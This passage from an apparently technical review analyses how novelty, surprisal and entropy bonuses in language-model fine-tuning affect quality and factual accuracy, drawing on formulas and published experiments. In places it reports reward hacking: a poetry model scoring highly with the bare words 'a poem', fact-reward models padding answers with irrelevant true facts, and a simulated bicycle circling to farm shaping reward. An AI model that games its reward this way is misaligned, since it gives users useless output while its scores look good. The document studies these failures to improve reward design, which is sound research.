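| 0 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 0.02% | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 74.7% | 24.8% | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 45.4% | 45.4% | 9.2% | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 9.9% | 29.9% | 60.1% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 94.7% | 0.24 |

As λ rises to 0.25, the unusual good answer's share grows a lot and quality hardly changes. That share peaks at about 47% just past the tipping point, when nonsense already has 17%. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 leaves almost nothing but nonsense.

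In practice the tipping point may be much lower than 0.5. Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, and GX-Chen and colleagues say 0.001 is common. A novelty weight of 0.1 on the surprisal of whole responses would therefore often be at or past the tipping point.

### When a novelty bonus raises quality

A larger novelty weight does not have to lower quality. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that, without a novelty term, the optimal policy gives two responses equally often when

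r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β [log p(y₁) − log p(y₂)].

In one example, the better answer has a reward of 1.0 and the worse one 0.75, but the worse one is about 6.7 times as common under the reference model. At β = 0.15, the optimal policy still gives the worse answer more often than the better one.

A surprisal bonus changes β in this condition to β − λ. If we ignore other responses, a novelty weight of 0.05 raises the better answer's share from 44% to 60%. The KL penalty had lowered that share because the better answer was rare, and the bonus partly offsets this effect.

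More generally, under the optimal policy,

rate of change of average reward with λ = (1/β) × covariance of reward and surprisal,

where the covariance is over the policy's own responses. Quality improves as λ grows for as long as the policy's more surprising responses are also its better ones. Both advocates and critics can therefore be right, on different tasks or at different values of λ.

For free text, the covariance will usually turn negative at some point, because the most improbable strings are gibberish. Once λ exceeds β, a worse response y_b overtakes a more probable and better one y_a when

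λ > β + [r(y_a) − r(y_b)] / log [p(y_a) / p(y_b)].

In the three-answer example, nonsense becomes the most frequent answer at λ ≈ 0.67. The reward gives much less protection against nonsense in longer texts, because a garbled paragraph can easily have 500 nats more surprisal than a good one. If the good paragraph's reward is 0.8 higher, the garbled one still becomes more likely once λ exceeds β by more than 0.0016.

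The example also understates the danger by treating nonsense as a single response. Suppose a million different nonsense strings equally share the same total probability of 0.001. Without a novelty term, nonsense as a whole still gets 0.02%, because the exact solution also holds for groups of responses with equal rewards. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), for instance, applies the same formula to whole solution strategies.

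With a surprisal bonus, the number of nonsense strings matters, because each one is now a million times rarer and so gets a larger bonus. At λ = 0.25, which is only half of β, the total share of nonsense rises from 0.5% to 83%. Good answers can also be worded in many ways, but there are far more ways to write nonsense.

The quality threshold in MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues' method, avoids this problem if nonsense gets a low quality score. With a threshold between 0.2 and 1, the two good answers get almost exactly half each and nonsense gets 0.01%, however many forms the nonsense takes.

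### Rewarding the policy's own surprisal

An entropy bonus also rewards surprisal, but this is calculated under the current policy, so the bonus for an answer shrinks as the policy gives that answer more often.

Adding λ times the policy's entropy to the objective and collecting terms gives

Σ π(y) [r(y) + β log p(y)] − (β + λ) Σ π(y) log π(y),

and the optimal policy is

π*(y) ∝ exp( [r(y) + β log p(y)] / (β + λ) ).

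This matches the optimum that Slocum and colleagues derived for Soft Preference Learning.

The novelty weight appears only in the denominator. Raising it narrows the gaps between responses but never changes their order, so a response that was less likely than another at λ = 0 stays less likely. For the same three answers and β = 0.5, the shares are:

| Novelty weight λ | Common good answer | Unusual good answer | Nonsense | Average reward r |
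|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 9.9% | 0.02% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 24.6% | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 64.9% | 31.1% | 3.9% | 0.97 |

At λ = 1, the probability of nonsense is 95% with the surprisal bonus and 4% with the entropy bonus. Even with a very large λ, the entropy bonus would only bring each answer's probability to one third.

An entropy bonus keeps individual responses in order, but nonsense can become common overall. If a million strings again share the nonsense probability, together they receive 23% of the total probability at λ = 0.25 and over 99% at λ = 1. An entropy bonus is therefore safer than a surprisal bonus of the same weight, but a large one can still ruin a policy that writes free text. Slocum and colleagues note that the entropy bonuses used for exploration in reinforcement learning tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than those they considered.

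### Where real training departs from the formulas

Both formulas assume that the bonus applies to the surprisal of the whole response and that training reaches the optimum. Published methods rarely meet both conditions.

Franceschelli and Musolesi trained with their CoVO score, which rewards surprisal under a frozen model, at a weight of 1 and with β at either 0.05 or 0. CoVO averages surprisal over tokens, which divides the weight by the length of the response. For a response of 100 tokens, the effective weight is 0.01, well below the tipping point of 0.05 when β is 0.05. If the score used whole-response surprisal instead, the weight of 1 would be 20 times that tipping point.

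GRPO then divides the scores by their standard deviation within the group. If this standard deviation is 0.1, the division has the same effect as cutting β to 0.005, and the effective novelty weight is again twice the tipping point. CoVO also compares each token with the most likely one and includes a separate term for value, so one cannot tell from the nominal settings alone whether a run favours improbable text for its own sake.

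When β = 0, there is no tipping point for the novelty weight to stay below. The optimal policy then produces only the highest-scoring text, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also notes. A surprisal bonus can therefore change which text scores highest, but it does not make the policy more varied.

Weighted DPO losses, such as those in Diversified DPO and CrPO, work differently because they add nothing to a reward. Suppose a share q of annotators prefer response a to response b, and the loss has weight w_a when a wins and w_b when b wins. The reward gap that minimises the loss is

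log [q / (1 − q)] + log (w_a / w_b).

If annotators split evenly between a and b and the weight on a is three times as large, DPO learns a preference for a that the annotators did not have. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of a against b by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If all annotators prefer the same response, the weight does not affect the best solution and mainly changes how fast training separates the two responses. Novelty weighting therefore has the most influence where annotators disagree.

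DARLING's diversity score resembles an entropy bonus, since an answer earns less as the policy repeats it. In a large group, an answer that makes up a share π of the responses earns about r(1 − π). If the two good answers in the example each have half the probability, each earns 0.5. Nonsense can earn at most 0.2 even if every nonsense string is different, so training suppresses it. This suppression may help explain why DARLING did better than a reward for unlikely responses, though it depends on nonsense getting a low quality score.

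Training also usually stops before the policy reaches its optimum. At λ = 1 in the surprisal example, the total reward is about 1.1 for the common answer, 3.3 for the unusual one and 7.1 for nonsense. But the starting policy produces nonsense only once in 1,000 samples, so a group of eight responses has less than a 1% chance of containing any. At first, most groups contain only the two good answers, and training shifts probability to the unusual one. A short run can therefore give good results even when nonsense earns the highest reward, so those results do not show that the same novelty weight is safe in a longer run.

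### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

In reinforcement learning, developers often add rewards only to help an agent learn faster. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when these extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem covers agents that move between states by taking actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token.

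Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one step later relative to one now. With γ = 1, the additions along a path are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

All the intermediate potentials cancel. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, for tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions and is usually set to zero. Every path from the same start then receives the same total addition, −Φ(s₀), so the best path does not change.

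Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, uses a simulated bicycle to show how a bonus that is not potential-based can go wrong. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the developer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, the bicycle gains 2 points by going forward and loses 1 by coming back, so it can collect points forever without reaching the goal. A potential-based bonus also takes away 3 points for each move back, so each round trip loses 2 points. The slides cite a 1998 experiment in which an agent with the first kind of bonus rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

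Ng, Harada and Russell also showed the converse of the theorem. If the developer knows nothing further about the environment, any other kind of added reward, apart from a positive linear rescaling of the reward, may lead to a worse policy.

The surprisal bonus almost has the required form. Let Φ be the surprisal of the text so far under the reference model. Each new token raises Φ by its own surprisal, so the bonus for a token is a difference in potentials. The guarantee fails only at the end, where Φ equals the surprisal of the complete response instead of zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) discusses this leftover term as the general problem with potential-based bonuses in tasks that end.

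Setting the final potential to zero would fix the problem by taking back the whole bonus on the last step. In the kitten example, "Fzqv" would earn 20 bits while the model wrote it and then lose all 20. For a KL-penalised policy, the net bonus would be the same for every response and would cancel out of the exact solution, leaving the optimal policy as narrow as before.

Sun and colleagues' curiosity bonus is further from the required form because it depends on a prediction network that changes during training. Forbes and colleagues note that almost all bonuses for curiosity and exploration depend on more than the current move. They cite an experiment in which an agent rewarded for reaching unpredictable situations kept watching a screen that showed random images. Gibberish can likewise remain hard to predict without becoming useful.

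To restore the guarantee, Forbes and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that can depend on the agent's whole training history and developed ways to convert other bonuses into this form. In two small grid worlds, the converted bonuses stopped the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up learning. They also describe an earlier method that reduces the bonus to zero during training.

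Whether a developer should want this guarantee depends on what the novelty term is for. The guarantee would suit mathematics if the aim is only to help the policy discover correct methods, which is how Li, Zhang and colleagues explain DARLING's better single answers. But if the aim is for a finished story-writing model to keep giving varied answers, the best policy has to change, so the guarantee would be unsuitable.

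### A limit on quality and surprise

Even with a perfectly designed reward, a system may be limited in how much novelty and quality it can combine. Varshney (2019), in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity*, derived such a limit for combinatorial creativity, in which a system makes new things by combining existing elements. The limit gives the most novelty a system can achieve at a given level of quality, much as the capacity–cost relationship in information theory gives the most information a channel can carry with a given amount of a resource such as transmitter power.

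The resemblance is closest when novelty is measured as Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence between the distributions of works in an inspiration set before and after the new work is added. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013) applies this measure to recipes and interprets it as how much a work changes an observer's view of the world, so the same work can be novel to one person and not to another.

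Suppose someone has read five crime stories and five romances, and classifies stories only by genre. An eleventh story has a Bayesian surprise of 0.004 nats if it is about crime and 0.095 nats if it is in a new genre. If the person had read 1,000 stories, one in a new genre would have a surprise of only 0.001 nats. This fits Varshney's finding that the limit depends directly on how mature a creative field is.

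In the genre example, a page of random letters could count as a new genre and score 0.095 nats of Bayesian surprise. Making the letters even less probable would raise their surprisal but not their Bayesian surprise. The reward would still have to measure quality to distinguish the random letters from a good story in a new genre.

Varshney extended the result to audiences with varied tastes and to cases where the system must estimate quality from examples, as a reward model does. The theorem limits the best possible combinations of novelty and quality. A particular model may fall well short of that limit and can then improve on both at once, so DARLING's results are compatible with the theorem. The theorem does not give the value of λ at which a language model would reach the limit.

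*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026), which Varshney co-wrote, did find a trade-off between originality and usefulness in language models' answers. The researchers did not train on a novelty reward, but strengthened the model weights that were important for creative prompts and not for ordinary ones. They recruited 720 people to rate answers from six models on two creativity tests. When the task was to suggest uses for everyday objects, the change raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and surprise by 0.43, but made the suggestions less useful. One highly rated answer, to turn a book into a giant marimba, scored well above average for originality but below average for utility.

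Schapiro and colleagues attribute the loss of usefulness to a trade-off already present in the unmodified models' answers. If surprisal and reward trade off in the same way, the covariance formula predicts that quality will fall as soon as λ rises above zero. However, human ratings of originality are not the same as surprisal, and when inventing uses for a book, the most original ideas are often impractical.

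## What happens to helpfulness as the novelty term grows

For a surprisal bonus, the formulas predict little harm at small weights, but above some threshold they predict a policy that produces mostly nonsense. Testing this requires training the same model several times with different novelty weights, which few researchers have done. Others kept the weight fixed and varied how often the bonus applied or how strongly a KL penalty constrained the policy. Most of these experiments measured helpfulness indirectly, through a reward model's score, accuracy on test questions or ratings from a judge model.

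### Tasks with a correct answer

In mathematics and similar tasks, a moderate novelty term can make a model more useful. *ExTra* (2026) adds a novelty reward to a reward for correct answers and varies only the novelty weight. Moderate weights improved both pass@1 and pass@16. A weight of 1.0 gave the best average, and a weight of 5.0 hurt performance substantially.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) trains models on problems without using their answers. Its method favours responses that agree with the majority answer in their group over those that do not, then ranks the responses within each set by novelty. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, raising the novelty weight from 0 to 0.5 increased average pass@16 on four benchmarks from 58.0 to 67.0.

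This reward also shows how a novelty weight can become too large. Responses that give the majority answer earn rewards in a higher band than the others, and the novelty weight sets the width of both bands. At a weight of 1.5 the bands meet, so the most novel minority response earns as much as the least novel majority response. Above 1.5 the bands overlap, and a novel minority response can earn more than some majority responses.

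### Adding diversity to a quality score

Open-ended tasks have no correct answer to check responses against. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests one of the widest ranges of novelty weights on such tasks. Its method, MoDA, prompts Qwen3-8B to answer as one of six numbered roles and rewards each role for differing from the others, provided the response meets a quality threshold. For comparison, the paper tests versions that drop the threshold and add diversity to quality in the reward, with novelty weights of 1, 10 and 100.

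These weights are less extreme than they look. A response's diversity score is (1 − s)/2, where s is its cosine similarity to the closest other response in the group. If s is 0.8, the score is 0.1, so a weight of 1 adds 0.1 to the reward and a weight of 100 adds 10.

At a weight of 1, the model's answers became slightly more varied, though much less so than with MoDA. At 10 and 100 they became far more varied, but the model did worse on a set of seven tests, including mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, when it answered in its numbered roles. A version trained on diversity alone gave the most varied answers but had the lowest accuracy without a role, and its accuracy collapsed entirely when it answered in one. The decline therefore begins somewhere between weights of 1 and 10, a range the sweep did not test.

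A gentler result comes from Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*. They trained models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to play characters, using the reward

sᵢ = Rᵢ(preference) + λ Rᵢ(diversity).

A judge compares responses in pairs, in both orders, and training ignores a pair if the two verdicts conflict. For a constant γ, a losing response gets −γ, the shortest winning response gets +γ, and longer winners get less. The diversity part of the reward runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far a response lies from the average meaning of its subgroup. As Cao and colleagues raised λ, diversity rose steadily and role-playing quality stayed largely stable.

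The formula may explain why quality could hold up. With γ = 1, a losing response can overtake the shortest winner only if λ is greater than 2. Below that, diversity still affects how strongly training favours each response, but it cannot put a losing response ahead of the shortest winner. Role-playing quality might well fall at larger values of λ.

The same settings can also produce very different amounts of variety in different models. On NoveltyBench, MoDA raised the average distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.22 to 0.47 when the model answered directly, and the benchmark's quality score rose from 4.58 to 5.47. When it reasoned before answering, the distance rose from 0.26 to 0.80 and quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Quality can fall sharply even when variety increases only slightly. GLM-4-9B's distance rose from 0.41 to 0.52, and its quality fell from 4.14 to 2.70.

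### Weights on the DPO loss

CrPO multiplies the DPO loss for each preference pair by weighted scores for the preferred response. Ismayilzada and colleagues varied these weights from 0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.5 and averaged the results over three random seeds. For most of the scores, a weight of 0.5 brought the largest gain, and higher weights added little or slightly worsened the result. For quality, the best weight was 1.0. Models trained with any weight above zero outperformed the model trained without added scores, with only a minimal drop in quality.

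The sweep may hardly have changed how much novelty counted, so it may not show that developers can raise the novelty weight safely. In CrPO's single-score models, the other weights are zero. If one pair's preferred response has three times the novelty score of another pair's, the first pair therefore counts three times as much whether the novelty weight is 0.5 or 2.0.

If the sweep used the same arrangement, going from 0 to 0.5 introduced the novelty weighting, and every later step only multiplied the whole loss by a constant. That is similar to raising the learning rate, and common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel it out. The results would be fairly flat above 0.5 even if weighting novel examples more heavily did serious harm.

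Adding a second score, such as quality, changes how much each response counts. Suppose two preferred responses have novelty scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and both have a quality score of 0.5. With novelty alone, the first counts four times as much as the second. If the developer adds quality with the same weight, the totals are 1.3 and 0.7, so the first counts less than twice as much.

Ismayilzada and colleagues found that when they trained models for novelty, diversity or surprise, adding a quality score to the training improved quality but lowered the model's score on the original property. The same happened when they added quality to a model trained for all three.

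### Rewarding more of the tokens

Sun and colleagues gave their curiosity bonus a small fixed weight and varied the share of tokens that could earn it. Their standard rule excludes the policy's top choices, so about 20% of tokens are eligible. They compared this with making 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of tokens eligible.

Beyond a certain point, applying the novelty bonus to more tokens lowered quality without increasing diversity. For Gemma-2B on the summarisation task, applying it to 60% of tokens increased diversity by an average of about 3%. Applying it to all tokens produced about the same diversity as applying it to 20%, and lowered the reward-model score by 0.07. On instruction following, extending the bonus also left diversity about the same and reduced the score significantly.

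The experiment changed which tokens earned the bonus as well as how many. When Sun and colleagues gave the bonus to larger shares of tokens, they chose the tokens at random, so some were already the policy's first choice. Rewarding those tokens does not make the policy more likely to choose different ones, which may be why diversity did not rise.

They also compared their method with an earlier one that rewards whole responses for differing from one another and adds a bonus for entropy. The earlier method lowered the reward-model score relative to ordinary RLHF in five of eight comparisons. The largest drop was for Llama-3.2-1B on summarisation, from 1.14 to 0.80, while its share of distinct word sequences rose only from 0.172 to 0.187. The curiosity bonus raised that share to 0.242 with a score of 1.17, so the amount of variety does not by itself determine how much quality is lost.

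### CoVO with and without a KL penalty

Franceschelli and Musolesi kept both weights in their CoVO score at 1 and trained models with and without a KL penalty. Removing the penalty doesn't change how the reward is calculated, but it lets the policy optimize the reward further.

They trained two instruction-tuned models on the 1,000 NoveltyBench prompts taken from real conversations and tested them on the 100 prompts written for the benchmark. Novelty is the number of distinct answers among ten. The quality score adds up the reward-model scores of the answers but gives nothing for an answer equivalent to an earlier one, so it also rises with variety. The last column divides quality by the number of distinct answers to separate the two:

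| Model | Novelty | Quality | Quality per distinct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.31 | 3.90 | 0.90 |
| CoVO, no KL penalty | 8.71 | 3.89 | 0.45 |
| CoVO, KL penalty with β = 0.05 | 7.13 | 4.88 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.62 | 3.51 | 0.97 |
| CoVO, no KL penalty | 4.52 | 3.91 | 0.87 |
| CoVO, KL penalty with β = 0.05 | 4.31 | 3.85 | 0.89 |

Without the penalty, the Llama model gave twice as many distinct answers, and its quality score did not change. Since twice as many answers contributed to that score, their average quality must have fallen. It fell by about half if all ten answers count equally, and by less if earlier answers count for more. Someone who wants ten ideas may be no worse off, but someone who reads only one answer probably is.

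With the penalty, the Llama model kept most of the extra novelty and its quality score rose by a quarter, though much of that rise came from having more answers to count. For Qwen, the versions with and without the penalty both improved on the original model, and the penalty made little difference.

One test prompt asked for three shops that sell summer dresses, without any other text. The original Llama model mostly gave bare lists. After CoVO training, many of its answers opened with a phrase such as "Here are 3 popular stores", but it still named many of the same shops. The quality score for this prompt rose from 2.82 to 6.40 as the number of distinct answers went from 1 to 5, a much larger improvement than the user would have seen.

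#### Poems that lose their form

The cost is easier to see in poetry, where many requests come with formal rules. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained Llama-3-8B, a model without instruction tuning, to write poems in a given tone and style, such as a dark limerick. They generated 125 poems from the training requests and 125 from new ones:

| Model | Line rules, training requests | Line rules, new requests | Tone, training requests | Longest passage shared with an existing poem |
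|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.360 | 0.413 | 0.634 | 149 tokens |
| CoVO, no KL penalty | 0.080 | 0.240 | 0.662 | 8 tokens |
| CoVO with KL penalty | 0.300 | 0.347 | 0.661 | 16 tokens |

The first two columns show how well poems in fixed metrical forms kept to their line structure. The last column is for the training requests, where the line structure score fell by more than three-quarters without the penalty and by a sixth with it. A separate syllable score fell from 0.162 to 0.061 without the penalty and to 0.132 with it. The differences in tone are within the margin of error.

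The trained models stopped copying, which is an improvement for anyone who wants a new poem. When asked for a happy sonnet, the original model had reproduced almost all of Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow", which is not a sonnet.

Scores fell less for a second model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its score for line structure on the training requests fell from 0.520 to 0.440 both with and without the penalty. Its tone score fell from 0.817 to 0.744 without the penalty and to 0.779 with it, though the margins of error overlap.

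One of the Llama poems that scored highest for originality without the penalty was a "dark ballad" that read in full: "a little silver is / an awful way / a few / and it's all." It is unexpected, but it barely makes sense and does not tell a story, as a ballad normally would.

#### When originality outweighs value

One of CoVO's adjustments, which compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, controls how much originality counts. Without it, even the most likely token adds to the originality score. If that token has a probability of only 1 in 8, choosing it adds 3 bits.

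Removing the adjustment roughly doubled the Llama poems' average originality score before any training, from 0.80 to 1.65. The value score changed proportionally less, from −4.30 to −5.35. Franceschelli and Musolesi then trained new models on the unadjusted score, which in effect gave originality a larger weight.

These models wrote more ungrammatical and repetitive poems. Franceschelli and Musolesi attribute this to originality dominating the reward, so training mostly pushed the model away from the behaviour it had before, including the rules of language it had learned. The KL penalty only partly offset this.

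Most of the automatic measures barely reflected the damage, because the poems still had line breaks and roughly the right tone. For the Llama model trained without the penalty, the score for line structure fell from 0.240 to 0.107 on new requests but rose from 0.080 to 0.300 on the training requests. Franceschelli and Musolesi found the bad grammar by reading the poems. A developer who tracked only the averages while raising a novelty weight could easily miss a similar decline.

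Removing the adjustment was not always harmful. For the Qwen model without the KL penalty, it raised the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench from 4.52 to 5.73, and quality stayed about the same. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that a weaker starting model loses less by moving away from its usual answers.

#### A two-word poem

Even with the adjustment, the Llama model trained without a KL penalty sometimes exploited the reward. It learned to include words associated with the requested tone, and one response that consisted only of the words "a poem" got one of the highest possible scores.

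Every request asked for a "poem of high, award winning quality", so the words "a poem" may have made that wording easy for the frozen model to guess, which raises the value term. They are also an unusual response to such a request, which would raise the originality term. A useless response could therefore score high on both terms. Franceschelli and Musolesi saw only a few such failures, and the KL penalty largely prevented them.

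#### Little change in mathematics

A third experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that already specialised in mathematics. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's on both test sets, GSM8K and MATH, whether training used CoVO alone or combined it with a reward for correct answers. With CoVO alone, the entropy of the model's outputs rose by about 4% to 6%.

The novelty weight was again 1, but the learning rate was a hundred times lower than in the NoveltyBench experiment, which may explain much of the difference. The learning rate and the length of training also affect how far a policy moves, so two runs with the same novelty weight can shift the policy towards novelty by very different amounts.

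#### Opposite effects of the penalty

Sun and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found the opposite of the CoVO results. Raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made Gemma-2B's responses more diverse and lowered its reward-model score, in ordinary RLHF and with the curiosity bonus.

The likely reason is that the two rewards push the policy in different directions. Ordinary RLHF concentrates the policy on a few well-rated answers, and a small curiosity bonus only partly counteracts this. Staying closer to the reference model therefore preserves variety. CoVO pushes the policy towards text to which the reference model assigns low probability, so staying closer reduces novelty and protects quality. This does not explain why Kirk and colleagues found less diversity at higher β in ordinary RLHF.

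### Research ideas that are harder to carry out

The clearest case of a steady trade-off comes from research ideas. *LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) trained separate reward models for the novelty, feasibility and effectiveness of machine learning research ideas, using papers submitted to two major conferences and the reviews of those papers. Feasibility is how practical it would be to carry out the idea within one or two months with limited computing resources.

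They then trained a language model with reinforcement learning, along with a controller for each of the three qualities. The novelty controller changes the model's internal activations M to

M + εWM,

where W is a matrix learned during training and ε sets the strength. Training uses ε = 1, and the user can change it afterwards. The novelty weight in this experiment is therefore a setting applied to a finished model, not a coefficient in the reward.

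Li, Jing and colleagues raised the strength from 1 to 4 and scored the ideas from 1 to 10:

| Strength of the novelty controller | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Feasibility fell at every step, including the first, where novelty did not rise. In the scoring guide, 6 means achievable with reasonable planning, and 5 means possible with careful planning and modifications. The absolute figures are uncertain, because the model with only the novelty controller scored 5.3 for feasibility in the main experiment, much lower than the 6.1 in the first row.

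Ideas can become less feasible without becoming worse overall. In the main experiment, turning on the novelty controller raised novelty from 5.4 to 6.3 and lowered feasibility from 5.7 to 5.3, while the overall rating went from 5.7 to 5.8. The feasibility controller raised feasibility to 6.8, but novelty fell to 5.1 and the overall rating to 5.3. The more original ideas therefore received a higher overall rating than the ones that were easier to carry out.

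Using all three controllers and adjusting their strength from sentence to sentence worked better still. A research idea consists of a method and a plan for testing it, so the model can emphasise novelty in the method and feasibility in the plan. When fifteen experts rated ideas based on 30 papers, the model with adjustable controllers scored higher than the same model without controllers on novelty (5.7 against 5.2), feasibility (6.4 against 5.7) and overall quality (5.8 against 5.4), and almost the same on effectiveness. The steady trade-off appears when a developer raises novelty alone, so it does not rule out improving both.

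### The shape of the decline

The evidence fits a safe range of novelty weights, beyond which helpfulness declines, better than it fits a steady trade-off. *ExTra* and *Forty Shades of Blue* support this best, because both varied the weight of a novelty reward and raised it far enough that performance fell. Cao and colleagues found that quality stayed stable, which is compatible with this pattern if their weights were within the safe range. The research-idea experiment is the exception, but it measured practicality, which may conflict with novelty more directly than most forms of helpfulness do.

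The novelty weight alone is a poor guide to how much novelty reward is safe. A weight of 1 was the best setting in *ExTra* but had only a modest effect in *Forty Shades of Blue*, because the two papers score novelty on different scales. A more useful test is whether a worse response can get a higher reward than a better one by being unusual. Li, Zhang and colleagues avoided tuning a weight in DARLING, so their results do not show what happens when diversity is rewarded more strongly.

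Most of the sweeps also tested only three to five settings, too few to distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden one or to locate the tipping point that the formulas predict. The open-ended experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how larger models would respond. Larger models might tolerate more novelty because they have more good answers to choose from, or less because they are better at finding flaws in a reward.

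## What happens to factual accuracy and safe behaviour

A model asked for a story can easily replace its usual response with another good one, because there are many. But a factual question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so if the model already gives the true answer most of the time, rewarding it for answering differently mostly favours false answers.

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference model answers Canberra 90% of the time, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. Under a surprisal bonus, the optimal policy raises each of these probabilities to the power 1 − λ/β before the quality reward has its effect. With β = 0.1, the share of correct answers is:

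| Novelty weight λ | Reward model scores all three answers the same | Reward model scores Canberra 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 79% |

If the three answers were equally good opening lines for a story, the same shifts would not make the output worse. A question about the year of a battle, however, might have 100 plausible wrong answers. At λ = 0.1, a policy whose reward model could not distinguish the right year from the wrong ones would give the right year about 1% of the time.

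The effect reverses when the model is usually wrong. If it repeats a popular misconception 90% of the time and gives the true answer otherwise, a novelty weight of 0.05 raises the share of true answers from 10% to 25%. But the bonus favours rare answers whether or not they are true, so it would also raise the share of other rare falsehoods.

Variety in a factual answer can also be harmless. An explanation of photosynthesis can use different examples or a different order without changing any facts. The risk of factual errors is greater when novelty is measured by differences in meaning, as with DARLING's classifier, because changing a fact changes the meaning.

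### Mathematics as a partial test

A direct test would count a model's false statements at several novelty weights. *Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest, with its sweep of novelty weights. But general knowledge was only one of the subjects it tested, so the decline at high weights was not necessarily due to false statements.

Mathematics offers a cleaner measure of correctness. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained a mathematics model with CoVO, and in some runs added 1 point for a correct final answer. They tested it on 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 4,546 harder ones from MATH:

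| Training | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.96% | 33.55% | 483 |
| Correctness reward only | 78.18% | 33.19% | 469 |
| CoVO | 78.12% | 33.29% | 521 |
| CoVO with KL penalty | 78.12% | 32.79% | 533 |
| CoVO plus correctness reward | 78.33% | 33.76% | 503 |
| CoVO with KL penalty and a larger originality score | 77.37% | 33.00% | 564 |

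These differences are small. The model answered about 35 fewer MATH problems correctly after training with CoVO and the KL penalty, and about 10 more after training with CoVO plus the correctness reward. The sampling error on each MATH score is about 0.7 percentage points, and each row comes from a single training run. Training on correctness alone also lowered the MATH score slightly, so a change of this size does not necessarily come from the novelty reward.

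Longer answers may explain part of the largest drop. With CoVO and the KL penalty, 50 more answers ran past the token limit than with the original model, and a solution cut off before its conclusion probably counts as wrong.

The last row comes from runs without the adjustment for the most likely token, which raised the average originality score by more than 40%. Accuracy was lower than in the adjusted version on GSM8K and higher on MATH. This fits Franceschelli and Musolesi's suggestion that a model loses less by departing from its usual answers where it was already weak, but the evidence is only about ten questions on each test.

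The experiment may also understate the risk to factual accuracy. CoVO scored the worked solution but not the final answer, so the model could score well on originality by reaching the right number in an unusual way. It couldn't do this when asked to name a country's capital, because that question has no worked solution to vary.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also tested each model by taking its most probable token at every step, which can hide a loss of accuracy. In the first column of the Australian example, Canberra is still the most probable answer at λ = 0.05, so the model would pass such a test, even though the error rate for randomly sampled answers would rise from 10% to 31%.

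### Rewarding factual accuracy

Factual accuracy can suffer even when the reward has no novelty term. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that answer directly. Across six sets of questions that call for long answers, the reasoning models' rates of hallucination (claims that the available evidence does not support) were 10 and 13 percentage points higher. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy.

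They therefore built a reward for it. A program called VeriScore splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model check each claim. If F of the T claims are supported, the reward is

F / (T + 1) + a log(1 + F) + b · [1 if a judge prefers the answer to the reference model's, otherwise 0],

where a and b are weights. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

The first term measures precision, and the other two close loopholes that Chen and colleagues found. When they rewarded precision alone, the model wrote much shorter answers, because it is easier to get a few safe facts right than fifty. When they also rewarded the number of correct facts, the model could still raise its score with irrelevant ones. When asked who Leon Wildes was, one early model identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

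Training on the full reward lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct facts. A judge model still preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than half the time. Chen and colleagues trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original version, so the test was not fully independent of the reward. The result still suggests that training can improve accuracy and detail together when the reward measures both.

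Each additional term can still outweigh accuracy. An answer with 10 claims, all correct, scores higher on precision than one with 45 correct claims and five false ones, by 0.91 to 0.88. If the judge rates them equally, the longer answer gets the higher total once a exceeds about 0.02.

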